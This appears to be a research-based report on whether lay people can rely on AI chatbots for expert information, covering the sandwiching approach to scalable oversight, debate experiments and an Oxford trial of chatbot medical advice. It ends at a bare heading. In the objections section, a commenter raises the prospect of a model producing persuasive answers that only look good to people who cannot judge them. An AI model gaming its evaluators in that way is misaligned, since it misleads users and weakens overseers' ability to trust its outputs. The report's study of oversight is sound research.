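# Can people rely on AI for expert-level information, and how could that be tested?

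## What it means for AI answers to be reliable

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in prose. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known chatbots built on them. People now ask these chatbots questions they would once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or a reference library.

Some of the best figures on use are for health. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, and a month later its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* reported more than 300 million. In the United States, the health-policy research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Some of these questions directly affect what a person does next. In the June 2026 survey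 behind Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 25% of adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

The claim to examine is that current AI can give expert-level answers in many domains, but that a lay user cannot depend on any particular one of them. An expert-level answer here means one that qualified practitioners would accept as meeting their own standard. A lay user is someone without training in the domain, who cannot check the answer from their own knowledge. (Many lay users think they can: 69% of KFF's monthly users felt confident of telling true from false health information from chatbots. KFF measured the confidence, though, and not the skill.)

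In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 independent experts wrote that leading AI systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects, and pass licensing exams in law and medicine. They also wrote that these systems sometimes give false information and fail at some basic tasks, and that current techniques do not reduce failures to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Their evidence stops at December 2025. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the finding about expert-level answers is more likely to hold now. Judging whether people can depend on those answers requires newer evidence and a clearer definition of "reliable", because people use the word for at least four different things.

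### Four senses of the word

When people call a source reliable, they often mean that it is usually right. This is accuracy, the share of questions in a set that the source answers correctly, and exam scores and leaderboards show it. Because accuracy describes the whole set, a user with a single answer can learn from it only how likely that answer was to be right before they asked.

Reliability can also mean that a source gives the same answer to the same question, however it is worded. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions, then repeated each question in several rewordings that they had checked for the same meaning. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 percentage points, but for up to 23% of questions, the grade on the original wording differed from the most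 common grade across the wordings. On a set of school maths problems, for example, GPT-3.5 scored 80.6% on the original wording and 82.1% by the most common grade, but the two results disagreed on 12.7% of the problems.

The 23% counts a move from a wrong answer to no answer as a change, because the factual questions were graded as right, wrong or not attempted. The models were also old by 2026 standards (GPT-4.1 was among the newest). But *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording changed 8–23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy.

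Consistency is worth little without accuracy. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) compared small models on clinical questions and found that Gemma 2 gave the most consistent answers but also the least accurate, with only 33–43.5% correct.

Reliability also depends on how serious the errors are. Someone who relies on a pharmacist can tolerate a wrong opening time but not a wrong dose, yet a measure of accuracy counts each as one error. Serious errors include errors of commission, which recommend something wrong, and errors of omission, which leave out something the user needed, such as advice to go to hospital that night. Under-triage, or judging a case less urgent than it is, usually has the effect of an omission. A hallucination, which is a false statement or invented source that the system presents as fact, is an error of commission. Omissions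 are harder for a lay user to notice because every sentence in the answer may be true.

Even very rare severe errors can matter when many people use AI. If 300 million people each asked one question a week and one answer in 10,000 contained a dangerous error, people would receive 30,000 dangerous answers a week. At that error rate, a test of 100 questions would most likely produce no dangerous errors.

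Finally, people may call a source reliable because it tells them when it might be wrong. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Users also need discrimination, meaning that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The most direct signal of doubt is abstention, or declining to answer when unsure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count abstention as a success when the system lacks support for a conclusion, although many scoring schemes treat it as a failure.

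From here on, "reliability" means the last three senses together: rare serious errors, stable answers, and a usable signal of when the system may be wrong. It does not include accuracy, which this report refers to separately.

Accuracy can also improve over time without a matching improvement in reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took a similar list of qualities from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and measured them in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on customer-service tasks but not on a set of general research tasks, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The tasks had multiple steps and involved tools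 such as a web browser, so the results apply only loosely to single questions and answers. They are still a reason not to assume that a more accurate model is more dependable in every other way.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy does not distinguish a system that fails on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The difference matters to a person asking a question.

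Two hypothetical systems, Fixed and Scattered, each answer the same 100 questions 20 times, for 2,000 answers per system. Both are 95% accurate, so each gives about 100 wrong answers. Fixed always gets the same five questions wrong and the other 95 right. Scattered has a 5% chance of error on each answer, independent of its earlier answers.

Suppose a user asks a question twice and compares the answers. Fixed gives the same answer both times, and that answer is right on 95 of the questions and wrong on the other five. Scattered has a 90.25% chance (0.95 × 0.95) of being right both times, a 9.5% chance (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) of being wrong exactly once, and a 0.25% chance (0.05 × 0.05) of being wrong both times.

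| | Fixed | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Questions right all 20 times | 95 | about 36 |
| Questions right at least once | 95 | 100 |
| Two answers disagree | never | 9.5% of the time |
| Both answers wrong | 5% of the time | 0.25% of the time |
| Majority of three answers is right | 95% | 99.3% |

When Scattered gives a wrong answer, asking again nearly always exposes the error, because the two answers differ. The user can't tell which one is right but knows to check another source. If the user acts only on matching answers, the error rate falls from 5% to under 0.3%. Asking Fixed twice, or 20 times, doesn't change its error rate. It may even leave the user worse off, because people tend to feel surer of something they have heard several times.

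Faghih and colleagues propose reporting two scores beside accuracy, one for questions answered correctly under every rewording and one for questions answered correctly under at least one. They call the difference between the two the reliability gap. The rows for questions right every time and right at least once correspond to these scores, but use plain repeats instead of rewordings. Fixed has no gap and Scattered has one of about 64 points, which would make Fixed look like the better system. Fixed also does better on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score, which is (2*p* − 1)² for a task with success rate *p*. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Fixed gets 1 and Scattered gets 0.81.

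For an engineer that ranking makes sense. Someone who tests Fixed on all 100 questions can write down the five bad ones, and then repair them or warn people off. Nobody can write such a list for Scattered. But the lay user doesn't have the list, and without it Fixed is the more dangerous of the two, because nothing the user can do with Fixed alone will reveal the problem. (Everyone who asks one of the five questions also gets the same wrong answer, so comparing notes with a friend who uses the same chatbot won't help either.)

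Statements of confidence don't automatically help the user. If both systems attached "95% sure" to every answer, both would be perfectly calibrated, but the label would be useless for telling good answers from bad. It would help if Fixed expressed doubt specifically on its five bad questions, which is called discrimination.

Real systems make errors of both kinds. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer, and inconsistent otherwise. As models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent ones held steady or rose slightly. They also tested a standard method of catching errors, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1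 is perfect, it scored 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors follow almost from the definition, since the method relies on variation and these errors have none. The trend with size is more worrying, but it comes from open models of 2024, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and may not hold for current ones.

Their results suggest that asking a different system is a much better check than asking the same one again, if the finding holds up. Of the questions on which one model made self-consistent errors, a larger model by a different developer made the same consistent errors on only 9.6%.

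### The parts of a test

Any test of AI answers has five parts: questions, people who ask them, a reference standard, a grader and a comparison group. A weakness in any of them can change what the score means.

Test questions may come from an exam, from researchers or from real users. Many medical and legal tests use vignettes, written case descriptions that stand in for a real patient or client. A vignette usually contains the relevant facts and few irrelevant ones, which is rarely true of a real person's question. This difference is one source of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests tend to overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

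Reliability depends just as much on who asks the questions. In most tests, researchers type the questions and specialists read the answers. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* is typical. It put 61 prompts about bacterial vaginosis to five chatbots, one message at a time, and had clinicians independently score the replies for safety, accuracy and other qualities. The paper acknowledges that this did not test, among other things, whether patients would understand the advice or act on it. To find that out, researchers have to let lay users ask the questions and record what those users decide. They can then measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

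The reference standard is whatever the tester scores answers against. If a question has one known answer, the standard is that answer. For most medical and legal questions, it is the judgement of experts, and experts differ. Agreement between independent raters is often reported as kappa, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (complete agreement). If two doctors each approve 90% of answers, they will agree on 82% by chance, so agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Reference standards can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 tasks in one benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The models' calibration looked better on the remaining tasks, because some confident, correct answers had been marked wrong on the faulty ones.

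Experts often set the standard for open-ended answers by writing a rubric, a list of what gains or loses marks on one question. An LLM grader, a language model that marks answers in place of a human, can then apply the rubric. This is cheap enough to cover many thousands of answers, but the grader's mistakes affect the score, so someone has to check a sample of its marks against human ones.

Even a sound test describes only the system that was tested. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the conditions of use, and evidence, and that the evidence is out of date once the model or the documents it draws on change. Much of the early literature doesn't adequately describe what was tested. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) is a checklist that 531 clinicians, researchers and others helped to write. It grew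 out of a review of 137 studies of chatbot health advice, most of which gave too little detail to identify the model. Fewer than 40% reported basics such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts. Without these details, readers can't tell which system the results describe or whether they apply to a current one.

### Compared with whom?

Whether a chatbot's score is good enough depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of a set of questions correctly (all figures in this example are invented). It would be worse than a specialist who scores 97%, about level with an ordinary practitioner who scores 88%, and far better than a person with a search engine who scores 70%. The right comparison depends on the decision being made. A hospital that wants to replace a specialist's opinion should compare the chatbot with the specialist. Whether a member of the public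 gains by asking the chatbot depends on what that person would have done otherwise. The test conditions matter too. When OpenAI compared its model with physicians, the physicians had unlimited time and the internet but no AI, which is a different test from a ten-minute clinic appointment.

For some people, the alternative to AI is no advice at all. In a March 2026 poll by KFF, 19% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they didn't have a regular one. In a West Health-Gallup survey reported by HealthDay (2026), 27% of recent users had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% had been unable to. But more than half of the respondents used AI to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor. For them, the right comparison is between a doctor alone and a doctor plus a chatbot.

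People without advice sometimes do the right thing anyway, so it would be a mistake to score "no advice" as zero and assume that any decent chatbot does better. A man with chest pain and nobody to ask may go to hospital. If a chatbot tells him that it is probably heartburn, he may stay at home.

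## The sandwiching proposal: experts as a check on AI-assisted lay people

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, described the problem of getting good advice from an AI system that has more knowledge than its user. Her main example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 had learned from a huge amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra thought it could probably give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it didn't reliably do so, because OpenAI had trained it to predict how a text would continue. A question about symptoms could easily get the sort of reply that a random internet user might post.

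Cotra asked how people who understood less about medicine than such a model could get the best advice it was capable of giving, and how they could tell whether they had got it. Developers have since solved much of the first problem by training chatbots to answer questions helpfully. Lay users still face the second problem.

Her interest came from AI safety. She expected that people would one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than any expert, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. She thought cases like medical advice from GPT-3 would be good practice.

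### How a sandwiching test works

Cotra proposed "sandwiching" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. Researchers would then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. For example, people who can't program might try to get good code from a model, or people who speak only English might try to get good French translations. They could use other AI tools to explain technical terms or summarise papers, and they could split a hard question among many people.

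Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a procedure:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model does better than typical people but worse than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable performance out of the model. They may question it or retrain it, but they may not use any help from experts, including anything that experts have already written.
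3. The non-experts stop when they are convinced that the model is doing well enough.
4. Experts judge the results and compare them with what the model does under careful expert supervision.
5. If the results fall short, the researchers change the method and start again. In the end they report whether any version worked and, if none did, how often the method failed and how harmful the failures were likely to be.

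In the medical version, people with no clinical training try to get only appropriate advice from a model, without consulting a clinician or a medical textbook. Bowman and colleagues suggest that the participants might ask a question in many different ways and accept only answers the model gives consistently, with consistent and reasonable-sounding evidence. The researchers don't expect this to work every time. This method would catch most errors by a system like Scattered, from the earlier example, but none by a system like Fixed.

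The experts have to stay out until the fourth step because lay users who later rely on the method won't have an expert to help them. If a cardiologist tells the participants that heart attacks don't always cause chest pain, they may catch several of the model's mistakes and get a good final score. But part of that score will be due to the cardiologist's help, so a lay user who tries the method at home won't do as well. Expert examples in the model's training data would cause the same problem, and Cotra agreed with a commenter on her post that the rule has to cover those too.

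The fifth step is a weak point because each time researchers see the experts' verdict and adjust the method, they build a little expert knowledge into it. Another commenter warned that the check works only if researchers don't try too many times. Bowman and colleagues want a method that works on the first attempt, without experts to correct it.

Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users who lack the software expertise to check a model's work try to steer it towards what they want, and an expert who took no part judges how closely the output matches what the users wanted.

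### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first experiment of this kind. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. One, MMLU, comes largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15–30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find what they needed.

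Each task had five paid participants, who answered 100 questions while chatting with the model and then a different 100 without it. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, and the researchers gave participants only general instructions for using it. The results below leave out one participant per task, because that person scored far above the others unaided (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories) and also beat the model.

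| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result on its own, and much higher than people working alone. They reported that several tactics helped. On exam questions, they asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, and asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

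The experiment was a simplified form of sandwiching. An answer key replaced the experts, and the "expert" score for exam questions was an earlier guess at how a panel of specialists would do. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which lay users wouldn't see in practice. Removing the strongest participants kept the test consistent with the sandwiching design but, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, also made cases where the model didn't help harder to see.

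The confidence figures matter more for reliability than the average scores. With the model, participants' average confidence on exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. When the weighted vote was at its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

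It is also unclear how much judging the participants did. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to answer exam questions correctly if they had exchanged more than one turn with the model. They suggest that some of the gain may have come from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

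A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could raise scores. The exam questions had four options. People who knew the answers to 43% of them and guessed the rest would score about 57%, as the participants did without the model. If they instead took the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, they would score about 75.5%. The participants actually scored 75.4% with the model. They could therefore have made this gain without any skill at telling the model's good answers from its bad ones. The calculation doesn't prove that they used the strategy, since the model was probably less accurate on the questions that people found hard.

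The strategy is little help to a lay user with a medical or legal question, who by definition has few answers of their own to contribute. It also requires people to recognise what they know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who answered 30 two-option questions alone were right 47% of the time but were 64.3% confident on average. (The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, so the usual gap is probably smaller.)

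Recchia and colleagues don't think the strategy explains the result on the stories. Participants could check the model's quotations against the text of the stories, which is much closer to real verification.

### What later experiments found

Several later experiments gave non-experts a more structured form of help called debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and the non-expert decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with a single AI adviser, which they instruct to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

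In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 non-experts for experiments on little-known scientific and technological topics. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, saw arguments from Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%), but people became more confident.

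Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so debate took people from somewhat below chance to somewhat above it. They started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Combining several people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%. People were also somewhat more likely to be right when they were more confident. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of judgements after debate were correct, compared with 75% of those that people made with at least 85% confidence. But people were that confident in only 27.6% of judgements.

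The pattern was similar in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier work, short debates did not help people with hard reading questions in the first experiments, but debate later beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see.

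These comparisons make a single adviser look worse than an ordinary chatbot would, because the adviser is wrong half the time and a real chatbot isn't. Carro and colleagues also wrote their own true and false statements without having experts verify them, so their experiment lacked the expert check that sandwiching calls for.

Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic adviser, which participants knew to be right most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The model's answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. People's scores rose from 55% alone to 71% after the conversation, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers.

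Half of these participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

Their second study gave people web access and more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer by GPT-4 and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. A separate group of ten people who searched the web without any AI scored 73%, although individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

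The most worrying result for lay users is that participants became more confident in the model's answer after looking things up, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think that people took evidence for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. If a wrong medical answer contains nine true statements and one false one, someone who checks three of them will probably come away reassured.

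GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models. A user who copied a current model's answers would probably do better, which makes it harder for people to improve on the AI. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the AI was better than people at the task, people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone. None of the experiments above involved people deciding what to do about their own symptoms. Trials of the public using chatbots come closer to testing that.

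Debate may help, but lay users can't assume it already protects them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using such oversight methods in production.

### Objections to the proposal

One commenter on Cotra's post thought the most likely failure was a model that produces answers which look good to people who can't judge them. Non-experts who reward the answers they like will reward a reassuring tone and plausible reasons as well as the truth. The commenter thought sandwiching was the most promising part of the proposal because it addresses this failure directly. But they put an 80% chance on nobody finding a method that works across domains without major conceptual progress. Businesses have faced a similar problem for centuries. An owner who knows no law, working with a lawyer who doesn't know what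 the owner wants, usually ends up with a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law.

Cotra agreed that the danger was real but did not share the pessimism. She replied that few people had worked on the problem, so nobody knew whether it was easy or very hard. Another participant suggested that an owner who could study law for a year might write just as good a contract, and that AI might provide the equivalent of that year of study by splitting a question into many small parts. The first commenter saw no reason to expect many short pieces of thinking to add up to one long one.

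So far the evidence favours the objection, at least for people who spend minutes rather than months on a question. The expert check can reveal that a method produces persuasive errors, but it can't protect someone who later uses the method without an expert.

Another objection was that better questioning might not be enough to get reliable medical advice from GPT-3. If the model held accurate medical knowledge and added mistakes when imitating confused people, better questioning could bring out the knowledge. But if it held a mixture of true and false medical statements with nothing to separate them, only an outside source of truth could sort the good advice from the bad. The commenter who raised this guessed that the reality lay somewhere in between. Cotra replied that researchers should look for tasks where a model seems able to do better than it does, but admitted that the line between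 lacking an ability and failing to use it is fuzzy.

Later experiments support the middle position. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model argued for the right answer this time. In another 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from different replies, or both. So questioning can separate some truth from error. But it works by exposing inconsistency, and they warn that it would probably fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other. Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors are of this kind.

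Experts also can't check the results once none of them is better than the model. Cotra anticipated this problem. She saw no particular reason for a method that had worked in several domains, and for people at several skill levels, to stop working when the model became slightly better than the best expert. Researchers could also give experts and lay people the same AI help and compare their results. With a good enough method, the two groups should reach the same results, because their own expertise would no longer matter.

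Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis is a reason to doubt the first reply. If people in the 2022 experiment did well because they knew things the model didn't, their advantage would shrink as models improved, and the method would fail when people needed it most. The second reply also has a gap, since experts and lay people could agree because both believed the same persuasive error.

Cotra's other suggestion was to check answers against what happens later. For example, a biopsy can settle a disputed diagnosis even if no doctor could have made it from the symptoms. This check works only for questions with a clear outcome, and even then it can mislead, because many patients recover after bad advice.

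## The Oxford trial: members of the public using chatbots for medical decisions

In the sandwiching experiments, people chose between a few answers that researchers had written. Someone with a new symptom has no such list, and has to decide what to tell the chatbot, what to believe in its reply, and whether to see a doctor. In a trial led from the University of Oxford, 1,298 members of the UK public tried to make such decisions for ten written medical cases. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that the chatbots on their own could nearly always name a condition that fitted the case. People who used the chatbots mostly couldn't, and did worse than people who looked for information in their usual way.

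### How the trial worked

Three doctors started from drafts based on national clinical guidance and revised the ten cases until they all agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers counted a condition as relevant if any of these four doctors had named it.

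The doctors' agreement is a stronger reference standard than one doctor's opinion. They reached it by rewriting each case until the right level of care was unambiguous, which also made the cases clearer than many real ones.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

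Participants imagined they were the patient in a written case. It gave their symptoms and details of their lifestyle and medical history, some of them irrelevant, so they had to work out what mattered. They then chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Most people did two cases, and each group produced 600 answers. The conditions part of an answer counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition, even if it also named wrong ones.

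### What people concluded

The researchers also gave the models the full text of each case to see how well they performed without a lay user in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
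| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. At those odds, if a third of chatbot users named one, a little under half of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had flagged.

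The four groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of choices were right overall, compared with 20% for guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The models alone averaged 56.3% on this question, so even someone who always got and followed a model's best advice would have chosen wrongly in more than four cases out of ten.

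In a plain-language summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues wrote that people are "better off not using chatbots". The results support this for working out what might be wrong, but not for deciding what to do, where chatbot users did about as well as other participants.

People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends or family for medical purposes, although they had done no better on either measure.

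### Where the right answers went missing

The 34.5% is the share of participants who wrote down a relevant condition at the end, though news reports have often treated it as the chatbots' own score. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, for example, describes a drop in the chatbots' performance between the lab and real-world conditions. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models. So about 26 percentage points of the drop occurred because the chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition, and at least another 34 because it did but the participant didn't write it down.

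Part of the loss happened before the chatbot replied. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and case. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, which might have pointed to the right answer.

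The chatbots also made mistakes of their own. Two of them started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. Two others seized on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", and wrote mainly about that. One recommended calling part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. (The participants were in Britain.)

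Participants had trouble picking out the right answer even when the chatbot had suggested it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were on the lists. This was only slightly better than the roughly 34% they would have gotten by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

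The scoring may exaggerate this part of the loss. It didn't penalize wrong guesses, so a participant who copied out every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%, twice what people did score. The instructions asked for all the conditions that participants considered relevant, but someone paid £2.25 to fill in an online form may have understood three suggestions and typed only one. But this can't explain why the control group did better, because the researchers scored its answers in the same way.

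Some of the participants' habits made things worse. Several mostly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which gave the chatbot little chance to suggest other causes. One justified a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did better. One held back some information and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions. Another, whose case was renal colic (severe pain from a kidney stone), guided Llama 3 back to the right answer after it misread the symptoms.

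### Two messages about one headache

Two participants asked GPT-4o about the subarachnoid haemorrhage case. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had written that the headache came on suddenly.

A severe headache that starts suddenly is a classic sign of a bleed, so a doctor would also take that detail seriously. But a doctor who hadn't heard it would ask how the headache began. The advice to lie down was dangerous even without that detail, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this case.

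Consistency tests like Faghih and colleagues' would not catch this failure, because they only compare wordings that mean the same thing. The two participants gave different information without knowing that the difference was important. The one who was wrongly told to rest in a dark room could not tell from that advice that one more word would have reversed it.

### Why exams and simulated patients didn't predict the results

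Developers usually test a chatbot's medical knowledge with exam questions and, increasingly, with conversations in which another model plays the patient. Both methods are much quicker than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues tried them on the same ten conditions to see whether they would have revealed the problem beforehand.

The researchers built the exam from 236 questions in MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, choosing ones that mentioned conditions relevant to the cases. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. But a model's score on the questions about a condition barely predicted how well people did with that model on the matching case. In several instances, the model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the case.

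An exam question gives the model all the facts it needs, in medical language, and asks it to choose from a few options. It doesn't test the two things that went wrong in the trial, which were noticing that a fact was missing and making a worried person understand which of three possibilities was the serious one. However, the lack of correlation between exam scores and human scores may partly reflect noise. Only six exam questions covered tinnitus and ten covered subarachnoid haemorrhage, so one lucky answer could move a score by 10 points or more. The large gap between exam scores and human scores is better established than the lack of correlation.

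In the simulation, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to act as someone with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and keep messages short. These simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Their results were also far more uniform than those of real participants, who varied when given the same case. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none.

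The simulation was also a poor guide to which cases people would find hard. On cases where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on level of care, real people scored only two or three points higher, with wide margins of error. On naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated. This is probably because one model played every patient. It can drop the medical vocabulary, but it still tends to describe a case completely and in much the same way each time, whereas real people leave out different things and some stop reading.

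### How far the results apply to current models

The trial's main limitation is its age. Bean and colleagues collected the data between 21 August and 14 October 2024, and all three models they tested are now well behind the best available. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using those models will also do better.

Better medical knowledge alone can't do much to help users identify conditions, because the 2024 models already identified them in 94.9% of cases when given all the details. Any large improvement there has to come from how a model handles the conversation. Better judgement could directly help users choose the right level of care, though, because the models' own advice on that was mediocre.

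The cases were also invented. Participants had no pain or fear, and had nothing to lose by being wrong. If a chatbot asked something the case didn't cover, such as whether the pain got worse when they pressed on it, they couldn't check, as a real patient could. On the other hand, they had a tidy written account of their symptoms, which real patients don't. It isn't obvious whether people with real symptoms would do better or worse.

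Nobody appears to have published a rerun with 2026 models, which would settle much of this. The nearest equivalent is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registered trial with 6,360 participants and 48 cases. Each person guessed what was wrong and how urgent it was, then used either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. Comparing the two answers can show how far each tool changed people's minds, which the Oxford trial couldn't do. The trial excluded people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six minutes, but people in the search group only if they finished in under three. This may favour the chatbot, because it could leave the DeepSeek group with more careful participants. The university finished the trial in July 2025 but does not seem to have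 published the results.

Some evidence suggests that newer models don't necessarily give better advice on where to seek care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 OpenAI models on 45 cases, ten times each, without lay users. The most accurate model, o1-mini, scored 78%, and accuracy did not improve overall with newer models. But these models are now old.

### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

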